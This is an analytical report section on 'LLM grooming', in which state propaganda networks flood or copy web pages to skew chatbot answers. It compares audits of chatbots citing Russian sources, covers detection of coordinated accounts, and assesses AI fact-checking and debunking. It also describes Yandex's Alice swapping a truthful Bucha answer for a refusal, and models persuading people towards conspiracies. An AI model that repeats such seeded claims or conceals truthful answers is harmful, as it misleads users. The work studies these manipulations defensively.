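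It is less certain that TigerWeb built the network for chatbots than the phrase "LLM grooming" implies. DFRLab thinks the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape the answers of some models. Sadeghi and Blachez quote John Mark Dougan, who told a Moscow conference that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". But Dougan worked for a different operation, Storm-1516, so his remark is poor evidence of TigerWeb's plans. The network can also get Russian state media past the EU's bans, an obvious use that has nothing to do with AI.

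### The Social Design Agency's encyclopaedias

The evidence of intent is better for the Social Design Agency, the company behind the Doppelganger campaign. *Russia's Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality, Documents Show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes 73 leaked files, dating from May 2023 to April 2026, that include plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites, news outlets and fake think tanks. One of the stated aims was to influence chatbots.

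A proposal dated 14 April 2026 called for a copy of Wikipedia for Armenia. Editors would watch which pages attracted the most readers and insert their own material there, including invented crimes attributed to a leading politician. The target was 5,000 daily visitors within three months, a deadline that fell after Armenia's June election. Baker and Bengani found three sites, created in January, with pages about Armenia copied from Wikipedia. The sites' hosting company suspended them on 9 June, two days after the vote.

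The German plan was much larger. A planning document from January cites 200,000 web pages and sets a target of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. Baker and Bengani report that the document describes the pages as already created, but osna.fm's *Russia Expands Covert Influence Operations Against Germany, Targeting Media and Elections*, which relays reporting by the German outlet t-online, describes them as planned. The reports also differ on whether the agency meant to edit 100 or 500 articles a month. Even at 500 a month, editing 200,000 pages would take 33 years, so nearly all of them would have to be unedited copies or automatically generated text. The document doesn't name the websites, so outsiders can't check whether they exist.

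The files themselves are probably genuine. Thomas Rid, the historian of active measures, assumes they are, and Baker and Bengani used old internet records to confirm that 42 websites shown in the agency's screenshots had existed. Almost all had used the same Russian server address.

Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubts that such copies can succeed, because they need many editors to stay up to date. A copy meant for chatbots might manage without human readers, but search engines would still have to select it over the original. That is more likely on subjects that Wikipedia covers badly or in languages with few articles. Katerina Sedova, a former State Department official, similarly worries that AI companies may not have enough specialists in smaller languages to keep manipulated sources out of their training data.

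The files that Baker and Bengani describe contain no evidence that any chatbot's answers changed. The successes the agency recorded were on social media. For example, it credited an invented story about Zelensky buying his mother apartments in Dubai with 86 million views.

### Five audits with very different results

Researchers have tested chatbots by asking them about Russian claims and marking the answers. NewsGuard published the best-known audit in March 2025. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tried to check it in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published that October. The British think tank Demos followed in July 2026 with an audit that Nilsson-Julien (2026) described in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*. The Global Disinformation Index (GDI) published *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) in October 2026. In November,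 a NATO-accredited centre in Riga published the largest study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026).

| Published | What the questions were about | Size | What the main figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 15 false stories that the Pravda network had spread | Ten chatbots | Answers that repeated the false story | 33% |
| October 2025 | 13 prompts based on the network's claims | 416 answers, four chatbots | Answers that confirmed the false claim | 5% |
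| July 2026 | 50 claims from a fake Russian human-rights group | About 3,000 answers, five models | Answers that endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate part of the debate | 16.6% |
| October 2026 | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | 256 answers, two models | Answers that repeated the claim, with or without a warning | 70% and 71% |
| November 2026 | 54 ordinary questions about Latvia's election | 18,263 answers, four assistants | Answers that cited a source owned or influenced by a hostile state, even if the answer was accurate | 4.0% in Latvian, 9.8% in English, 34.6% in Russian |

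The percentages come from tests that differ in what counts as a failure, how obscure the questions were, the language used, and which chatbots were tested. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict each other.

### Citing, repeating and endorsing

A chatbot can *cite* a propaganda site, *repeat* its claim or *endorse* the claim as true. GDI's researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which they say had not happened. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the claim without endorsing it. It reported that Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture, then added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral Large, a French model, once endorsed the claim, answering without any warning that Russia had taken the village.

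The choice of measure can halve a headline figure. In GDI's test, Mistral repeated a claim in 71 per cent of its answers and Claude in 70 per cent. Mistral presented the claim as true in 48 per cent of those answers and Claude in 28 per cent, which is about 34 and 20 per cent of all their answers. The Demos result could also have been much higher, at 47.5 per cent, if it had included the further 30.9 per cent of answers in which the models discussed the subject without revealing that the source was under sanctions.

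Ranking chatbots by how much they use propaganda sites can give the opposite order from ranking them by how they handle false claims. GDI found that Claude read more Russian state-aligned sites than Mistral did, but it also flagged or contradicted 60 per cent of the claims it repeated, compared with 20 per cent for Mistral. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, Microsoft's Copilot supplied nearly all the links to the Pravda network, but Google's Gemini confirmed false claims most often, in 13.5 per cent of its answers.

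NewsGuard's figure is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports that 33.5 per cent of answers repeated the claims, 48.2 per cent debunked them and 18.2 per cent were inconclusive. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard published neither its full set of prompts nor its marking rules, and that it mixed answers that repeated a claim with ones that flagged it as disinformation. The separate category for debunked claims suggests that NewsGuard did try to distinguish them, but nobody can check how well it did so without seeing the answers. NewsGuard also had a commercial interest in a worrying result, because it launched a service to protect AI companies from foreign influence operations alongside the audit.

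### Obscure questions and missing pages

Alyukov and colleagues tested whether data voids, where reliable pages are scarce, or deliberate grooming better explains why chatbots cite the Pravda network. On 22 April 2025 they gave 13 prompts in English to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They used four separate copies of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, for 32 answers per prompt. Five prompts came from NewsGuard, three concerned broad claims that the press had already debunked, and five closely matched obscure stories on Pravda sites.

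All 34 answers that cited the network were among the 320 answers to the NewsGuard prompts and the obscure prompts. None of the 96 answers about well-known claims cited it. This fits the idea of data voids, because a search for a well-known falsehood returns many debunks, while a search for an obscure one may return only the page where it originated.

The average rate doesn't show how much the chatbots differed, though. If nearly all 34 citations came from Copilot, it cited the network in roughly four out of ten of its answers to the narrower prompts. The study's 416 answers also came from only 13 prompts on one day, so different prompts could have changed the result considerably.

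The study nevertheless casts doubt on NewsGuard's 33 per cent. Chatbots confirmed a false claim in 21 answers. Even if all 21 had come from the five NewsGuard prompts, the rate for those prompts would have been 21 out of 160, or 13 per cent. Some of the gap must have another cause, such as NewsGuard's other stories, its wider range of chatbots or its marking.

GDI took the opposite approach and deliberately chose data voids. Its 70 per cent figure therefore measures what happens once someone has found a void, but not how often people's questions fall into one.

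Chatbots' answers also depend on how a question is worded. In its later audits, NewsGuard tested each claim with an innocent, a leading and a malicious prompt. Without the malicious prompts, its April 2026 test of the free version of Claude had 20 prompts on pro-Kremlin claims, and Claude repeated the falsehood in response to three of them (NewsGuard reports this as 15 per cent). With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 38 per cent. A separate ISD audit of four chatbots found that questions slanted towards Russia were more likely to bring up Russian state sources.

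The Demos audit used what one of its researchers called "lurid" claims, such as that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. All of them came from articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded. Few people would ask a chatbot about these claims unless they had already read them. The blog flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG* makes the stronger objection that the audit can't show whether the models found the claims by searching or had learned them in training. It also disputes evidence that the foundation designed its pages for AI. Demos found that 98 per cent of the pages placed no limit on how much text a crawler could extract, but a common website plug-in applies this setting by default, and many ordinary news sites have it too.

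### The language of the question

The Latvian study is the most useful of the five for judging what an ordinary voter might see. Over ten weeks around the vote on 3 October 2026, researchers asked Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above Google's search results) 54 questions on topics such as how the election worked, the parties, security and minority rights. Answers in Russian cited a hostile-state source nearly nine times as often as answers in Latvian. Propastop's *AI as a conduit for Russian propaganda* (2026) adds that the Russian answers used such sources more often on 52 of the 54 questions.

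These figures include sources that the researchers judged to be under a hostile state's influence. The most-cited source was a Russian-language news site based in Latvia, which they put in this category because it followed Kremlin narratives. The figures for sources that a hostile state owns are lower, at 17.8 per cent in Russian and 1.4 per cent in Latvian. The ratio between the languages is larger, though, so the judgement about influence doesn't explain the gap.

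A comparison with Sweden's election suggests that the problem is specific to Russian. Hostile-state sources appeared in 20.9 per cent of answers in Russian, 0.1 per cent of those in Swedish, and less than 1 per cent of those in Arabic or Somali. This also explains why ISD's audit, as Riddle reports, found that the language of the prompt made only a marginal difference. ISD tested English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but not Russian.

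The language of a question can affect what a model endorses as well as what it cites. The European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek was entirely accurate on a set of questions in English and Ukrainian, but used or endorsed Kremlin terms in 29 per cent of its Russian answers. Alice, the assistant made by the Russian company Yandex, endorsed propaganda in 86 per cent of its Russian answers. Alice also wrote a truthful answer about the massacre at Bucha, then replaced it with a refusal before the user could see it. A government with influence over the company that runs a chatbot can shape its answers without publishing millions of pages for it to retrieve.

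Most of the Latvian answers to factual questions were accurate. Claude, for example, relied on Russia's Central Election Commission to explain Latvia's voting system, but the explanation could have been correct despite its source. Harm is more likely when a question has no simple factual answer. When the researchers asked whether Latvia discriminates against Russian speakers, up to 80 per cent of answers used hostile-state sources. Only 5.4 per cent of the answers that cited the most common state media identified them as state media.

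### Does volume cause the effect?

The strongest evidence against the importance of volume is that the Pravda network, after publishing more than 5 million articles, supplied 1 per cent of the citations to hostile sources in the Latvian study. The assistants cited Russia's foreign ministry, the state outlet Sputnik and state-funded foundations much more often. Citations of hostile sources also did not increase as the election approached, as one might expect if propagandists had been flooding the web to influence it. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants choose their sources.

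That 1 per cent probably understates the network's influence on obscure subjects, because voters' questions about an election are rarely about its stranger stories. But it suggests that copying an article 150 times adds little when a chatbot can find the original at TASS.

A lack of reliable pages doesn't fully explain the results either. The hostile sources in the Latvian study appeared most often on well-documented topics, including history and language policy, where reliable pages existed but the assistants used others. Those reliable pages may have been mostly in Latvian, so that a search in Russian found far fewer of them than a search in Latvian. The study recommends that public authorities publish reliable information in more languages, which would help if this is the reason.

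The distinction between grooming and data voids is also less clear than the debate implies. Anyone who invents a story creates a data void, because no reliable outlet has written about something that never happened. Until a fact-checker responds, the propagandist's page is the best match for a question about it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could exploit voids this way, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish instead of concentrating on obscure subjects.

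A campaign can also fill a void without targeting chatbots. Lawfare notes that Storm-1516 spreads its stories across so many sites that they appear in search results anyway.

On this evidence, a propagandist gains more from covering many subjects than from publishing many copies. The first page on an invented story may be the only one a search finds, while the thousandth copy adds little. Generative AI could help by making it cheaper to write on new subjects and in neglected languages, but most of the Pravda network's output is translated copies. A good test would vary the number of propaganda pages and the number of reliable pages separately, but nobody seems to have published one.

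How many people see the result depends on how often they ask:

people who see the claim = people who ask × share of answers that repeat it

Suppose a million people ask a general question about the war, and one answer in 1,000 repeats a particular falsehood. Then 1,000 people see it. If 200 people ask about an obscure village and 70 per cent of the answers repeat the false claim, 140 people see it. I invented these numbers because AI companies don't publish how often users ask such questions. People who ask about the village have probably already come across the claim, so the chatbot's main effect on them may be to confirm it. That could help a propagandist a good deal, but none of the five audits measured what users believed after reading an answer.

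### Other governments and companies

Other governments are trying this too. In August 2026 journalists reported on the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a supposed think tank funded by Israel. Havas Media, a French public relations firm, hired the American advertising agency Piro to fill the institute's website. According to Novak, the *Guardian* counted 124 reports, totalling more than 560,000 words, published there in nine days. At 2,000 words a day each, more than 30 full-time writers would have been needed to produce them.

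In *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, Gault (2026) gives several reasons to think the articles were meant for chatbots. Every headline is a question, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?", and the site includes a file that helps language models read it. Piro also sells a service for shaping how AI describes its clients. A detection tool classified the three articles Gault tested as entirely AI-written, apart from their bibliographies.

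The institute is only partly covert. Its pages carry a notice naming the company that distributes the material, and American law requires Havas to report its work for Israel to the Justice Department. But the institute is not a legal entity and has no address or named researchers. A chatbot that cites it may repeat the impressive name without the notice. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the institute has changed any chatbot's answers.

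Companies sell the same kind of help to ordinary businesses as "generative engine optimisation". Miller counts more than 50 firms in this market. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* reports that Chinese online shops sell such tools for about $520 to $4,765 for three months. One provider, with more than 200 clients, guarantees a place in the top three on any AI platform. It couldn't keep that guarantee for four clients competing over the same question. Governments that buy these services face the same limit, so the advantage should shrink as more of them buy them.

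### What AI companies have changed

AI companies have announced few specific changes in response to the audits. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had offered the model Demos tested only to developers and had since retired it, and that its teams work to disrupt covert influence operations. Mistral similarly said that Demos had tested a raw model, which lacks the extra checks in its finished product. A source familiar with Anthropic described its systems for limiting misinformation. Google and xAI had not replied when the article appeared. Ordinary users of the finished products may get better answers than Demos did, but none of the replies explained how a company decides which websites its chatbot may use.

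The clearest sign of a change comes from the Latvian study, in which Claude almost entirely stopped citing Sputnik's Latvian site and RIA Novosti shortly before the election. Propastop suggests that Anthropic may have changed its search or filtering system, though the timing could be a coincidence. Across the whole study, Claude still cited hostile-state sources in 41.4 per cent of its Russian answers. Claude models had excellent results in the Estonian test without search, so training a model to recognise propaganda evidently doesn't stop it from citing propaganda outlets.

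Companies have some control over how often their products cite hostile-state sources. Google makes both Gemini and AI Overviews, but Gemini cited such sources in 57.5 per cent of its Russian answers and AI Overviews in 20 per cent. OpenAI's search had the lowest rate, at 16.8 per cent.

GDI tried blocking a list of 191 known propaganda sites from Claude's search results. The block reduced the number of answers for which these sites appeared in the results from 30 of 34 to one. But the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to show that blocking fails, but other pages may have carried the same claims, and blocking sites does not supply the reliable page that was missing.

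## AI used against propaganda: detection, fact-checking and readers' reactions

AI could weaken a high-volume campaign by helping platforms remove its accounts before anyone sees their posts, or by correcting what people believe after they have seen them. AI's effect on readers' trust is harder to predict.

### Finding accounts that act together

Because a language model can reword every post and AI-text detectors are unreliable, investigators look at how accounts behave. For example, if 40 accounts link to the same obscure website within a minute, and the same 40 share another obscure link the next day, they are very unlikely to be acting independently.

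A common method starts with a list of each account's actions, such as the links it shared and the posts it reposted. Software compares every pair of accounts and connects those whose lists overlap more than chance would explain. Investigators then examine the densely connected groups. Suppose 10,000 links are circulating and two accounts each share 20 of them at random. The expected overlap is

20 × 20 / 10,000 = 0.04 links

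so an overlap of eight would be extraordinary. But people don't choose links at random, and two supporters of the same party could easily share eight articles from the same newspaper. The software therefore has to give more weight to rare links than to popular ones.

Operators can avoid some of these checks too. *TeleTwin* (2026) points out that most methods rely on surface overlap, meaning identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or close timing. It cites a simulation in which older bot detectors were less accurate on a network of AI-run accounts. *Beyond Content* (2026) draws a more optimistic conclusion from earlier research, that timing and habits often expose manipulation even when the content varies. Evasion also has a drawback, because an operator who spreads 40 posts over a week to look natural gives up the speed and repetition that are supposed to make high-volume propaganda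 work.

Behaviour does not always reveal whether accounts belong to a manipulation campaign. Fans and protesters often post the same thing at the same time, and *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that such patterns do not always come from manipulation. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compared accounts in known campaigns with ordinary accounts. On one measure, bots in an AI-driven network looked much like people. Accounts in one campaign from Venezuela and one from Uganda also differed little from ordinary accounts, and the paper notes that some campaigns employ real people.

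When fake accounts are rare, even a detector with a low error rate can flag mostly genuine ones. If 1,000 of the million accounts in a discussion are fake, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the genuine ones will flag 900 fake accounts and 9,990 genuine ones. More than nine in ten flagged accounts will then be genuine. If the detector wrongly flags only one genuine account in 10,000, about nine in ten flagged accounts will be fake. A platform that removes accounts automatically needs an error rate near the lower figure, while one that only passes them to an investigator can tolerate more mistakes.

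Nobody can give a general error rate for these methods, because researchers mostly test them on accounts that a platform has already caught. Good results on those accounts are a poor guide to performance on the ones it missed. *TeleTwin* tries to avoid this problem by simulating Telegram discussions in which the researchers know which accounts are fake, but its results depend on how realistic the simulated operators are.

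Platforms have a large advantage over outsiders in detecting propaganda because they can see login addresses, devices and payments. For example, Meta found that the people running Spamouflage apparently shared an internet connection, which rewording the posts would not have hidden.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Removing a false claim comes too late for people who already believe it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory with evidence that addressed those reasons, while a control group talked to the model about something unrelated. The conversations reduced belief by about 20 per cent, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect was still present two months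 later. Costello and colleagues published a correction to the data in September 2026, and the main analyses, which now cover 2,044 believers, still show a fall of about 20 per cent.

In two experiments with 2,193 Americans, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature of the AI conversations at a time to find out why they reduce belief. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew its purpose was to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when its replies were half as long. A single message tailored to the person also worked. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without facts or arguments.

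This agrees with the British experiments on political persuasion, where instructions to use facts and evidence helped more than personalisation. It also suggests that the believers were more open to evidence than many psychologists had assumed. Who supplies the evidence seems to matter less, since Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human.

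State propaganda often concerns events so recent that little evidence is available to either side. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), conversations of about seven minutes with a language model reduced belief in conspiracy theories that had emerged immediately after two crises, one of them the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk. The conversations also reduced suspicions of a cover-up.

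Propagandists can use the same technique. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) randomly assigned people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory to a model that argued for or against it. The models that argued for a theory also persuaded people. The researchers had to give misled participants a second conversation to correct the false claims.

Like the other studies of AI conversation, the debunking experiments used people who had agreed to take part. The researchers also told the model which side to take, so it never had to determine whether the theory was true, which a fact-checker must do for every claim.

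### When the model has to decide what is true

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, showed people political news headlines along with a language model's verdict on each. The model recognised most of the false headlines, but when it wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed that headline less, and when it was unsure about a false one, people believed that headline more. Fact-checks written by humans made people better at telling true headlines from false ones. According to the 2023 version of the paper, people who chose to look at the AI's verdicts became more likely to believe false headlines but not true ones.

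The model in that experiment is now several generations old, and a current one that can search the web would make fewer mistakes. But the model's age has little to do with how people responded to a wrong or uncertain verdict, and a newer model also has to find good evidence. DeVerna later led a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that models relying on what they had learned in training scored only about 0.1 to 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reasoning and web search did not solve the problem, but well-chosen evidence helped a great deal. The task was harder than sorting claims into true and false, because PolitiFact uses finer grades.

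### "@grok is this true?"

Since March 2025, anyone on X has been able to tag Grok, the platform's chatbot, under a post and ask whether it is true, and Grok replies publicly. *@Grok Is This True?* counted almost 1.7 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, to check posts between February and September 2025. In its survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' verdicts made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. However, Republicans and Democrats reacted differently to Grok's verdicts when they knew the verdicts came from Grok.

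The best recent data on what people ask chatbots to fact-check comes from Wack and Warren (2026), two of the researchers who investigated DCWeekly. *Fact-check?* covers 47,899 requests from January and February 2026. Grok rated 51.4 per cent of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict as true. These are Grok's own verdicts, but Perplexity agreed with about four in five of them in a sample. So people who doubt a post seem to be wrong about half the time.

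Grok confirms true posts as readily as it rejects false ones because it answers whatever people ask. Wack and Warren calculate that, by contrast, only 8 per cent of verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations rated a claim true. The difference matters when a campaign wants people to doubt everything, because debunking falsehoods does nothing to restore belief in accurate posts.

Wack and Warren cite an updated version of the Grok study, in which three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, which is about as high as this measure can show, because the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. This may mean that Grok is nearly as good as a professional, or that the posts were too ambiguous for anyone to rate consistently.

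Grok did worse in wars, when new images spread before anyone had checked them. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found inaccurate and contradictory verdicts. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), on the 2026 Middle East conflict, reports that Grok sometimes failed to recognise manipulated material. Some of Grok's accurate answers cited professional fact-checkers such as Factnameh. Such a chatbot cannot fully replace human fact-checkers, because it gets some of its evidence from them.

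Grok's biggest weakness is that few people see its replies. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) studied 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that the median reply had 44 views. The X post accusing James Talarico of sexual assault had more than 1.3 million, almost 30,000 times as many. People also tend to ask late. The median request to verify a post in the study came six hours after the post appeared.

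### AI-written Community Notes

A Community Note can reach far more people than a correction published elsewhere because X attaches it to the post. Volunteers propose and rate notes, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes too, though people still decide which ones appear.

For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters in the political centre scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage shrank towards both extremes, especially on the right, and was minimal or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

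X displayed 13 per cent of the AI-written notes and 18 per cent of the human-written ones. AI writers could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so they usually started later and their notes collected fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker counted only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human ones.

X's own AI system has since become the largest single writer of notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that it wrote 52 per cent of the notes X displayed in June 2026. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42 per cent had only AI-written notes, so AI probably covers many posts that volunteers would have missed. The daily number of displayed notes rose by 86 per cent in about a year.

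How quickly a note appears may matter more than how many notes are written. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared. If a post's new views halve every six hours and a note cuts later views by the same 46 per cent, a note that appears after six hours prevents 23 per cent of all views. One that appears after 21 hours, the median in Bobek's data from before X allowed AI writers, prevents only about 4 per cent. X's system submits the first note on 60 per cent of the posts where it competes with other writers, but people still have to rate each note before it can appear. More than half of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for a note to be shown. AI has made notes easier to write, so the shortage is now of people to rate them.

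| | Grok's replies | Community Notes | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Median of 59 seconds after the request (Wack and Warren) | Median of 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok about the post (Wack and Warren) | No comparable figure |
| Accuracy | Agreed with a professional on 57.9% of posts | 97% of a sample about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, before AI writers (cited by Miller and colleagues) | Agreed with one another on 59.3% of posts |
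| Coverage | Answers found for 83% of requests | Displayed on 3.3% of the posts people asked Grok about | About 118,000 English-language reports from 39 organisations in 30 years |
| Audience | Median of 44 views | Everyone who sees the post after the note appears | Their own readers, and those of outlets that cite them |

The accuracy figures in the table come from different tests, so the three cannot be ranked by accuracy. The gap in coverage is clearer. The number of times people asked the two bots to check posts in eight months was more than 13 times the number of fact-checks the 39 organisations published in three decades, although many requests concerned the same posts.

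X's rules also prevent Community Notes from displaying a note that confirms a post is accurate, and more AI will not change that. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in Wack and Warren's sample, and X showed none of them.

### When readers learn how good the fakes are

Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* to test whether fear of fakes drives readers towards sources they trust. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, they gave 17,199 of the paper's readers one of two quizzes in February and March 2025. One group tried to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and the other had to say which countries pictures were taken in. The first quiz was designed to be hard, and readers got 28 per cent of the answers right, compared with 88 per cent in the second.

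The AI quiz made readers more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations, and lowered their trust in the news by about 0.1. Even their trust in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* fell, though only by about 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Yet their daily visits to the paper rose by 2.5 per cent over the next three days, and after five months about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions.

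Campante and colleagues explain this by treating news as a signal that is more or less accurate. AI fakes make every source less reliable, but a good newspaper can check its pictures, so its reliability falls less. Suppose a newspaper gets 2 stories in 100 wrong and a social media feed gets 5 wrong. If fakes raise these figures to 3 and 10, readers should trust both less, but the newspaper's advantage has grown from 3 stories to 7. Someone who wants accurate news should therefore rely on the newspaper more.

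The experiment is good evidence because it recorded what people did as well as what they said. But the effect on subscriptions is smaller in absolute terms than "a third" suggests, because few people cancelled in either group. Among the 6,158 subscribers the researchers could follow, the quiz seems to have kept about 35 from cancelling. The uncertainty is also large, with a plausible effect on retention of 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points. In a follow-up survey in February 2026, the extra worry about misinformation had disappeared.

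The participants were also unusual. About 94 per cent already subscribed to the paper, and they gave it an average trust score of 2.9 out of 3. The extra visits came from heavy readers, with no measurable effect on light ones. The result shows that people who trust a newspaper may turn to it when they become worried about fakes. It is weak evidence about people who trust no newspaper, who are more likely to read a site such as DCWeekly.

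The results also make it harder to measure the effects of campaigns that aim to create distrust. The quiz would have looked like a success for propagandists in a survey that measured only trust, but it led people to read more professional journalism.

### The liar's dividend

Readers can also suspect that real news is fake. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic, and they were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter and to rate the outlet highly. The researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, so people who already disliked the outlet may have been quicker to call its picture fake. Still, the results suggest that fakes published elsewhere could harm an honest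 outlet.

As convincing fakes become common, people caught doing wrong can more easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally near Detroit.

This could work even on reasonable people. Suppose hidden cameras record ten corrupt officials taking bribes, and someone fakes one more recording. A viewer who sees one of these 11 recordings can be 91 per cent confident that it is real. If AI raises the number of fakes to 50, the viewer should be only 17 per cent confident, unless someone trustworthy has checked the recording. The ten officials benefit even though they made none of the fakes.

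The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this tactic by showing more than 15,000 Americans reports of political scandals, some followed by the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. They ran these experiments before AI video became convincing, so the claim may now be more effective against real videos.

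The liar's dividend depends less on a campaign's volume than persuasion does. People need only know that good fakes exist, which they can learn from news reports, official warnings or a newspaper's quiz. High-volume propaganda may add to the doubt, but nobody seems to have measured how much. The best remedy is probably someone both sides trust to authenticate evidence. Germany has newspapers that many readers trust to do this, but a country where every outlet belongs to a political camp may have nobody who can.

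### Who can use these defences

Most of these tools belong to platforms and AI companies. Outsiders can build AI writers for X's Community Notes, and 19 AI writer accounts were active in June 2026, including X's own. Users can ask a chatbot to check a claim, but X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high.

The American government has largely withdrawn from this work. Besides the FBI's task force and the intelligence director's centre, the Trump administration closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation in April 2025, arguing that the office had helped to censor Americans.

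Platforms have also moved from professional fact-checkers towards volunteers. Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 and introduced its own version of Community Notes. TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. If AI fact-checkers rely on articles by professionals, cutting funding for that work could eventually make the AI worse.

Researchers have lost much of their access to data. X ended free access for researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, in August 2024. Wack and Warren got their sample of requests to Grok through Sprinklr, a commercial monitoring service. X does publish every Community Note and rating, so researchers know much more about notes than about the campaigns the notes are meant to counter.

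The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to apply for data that platforms do not publish. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The law could give European researchers the platform records they need to measure how a campaign affected its audience.
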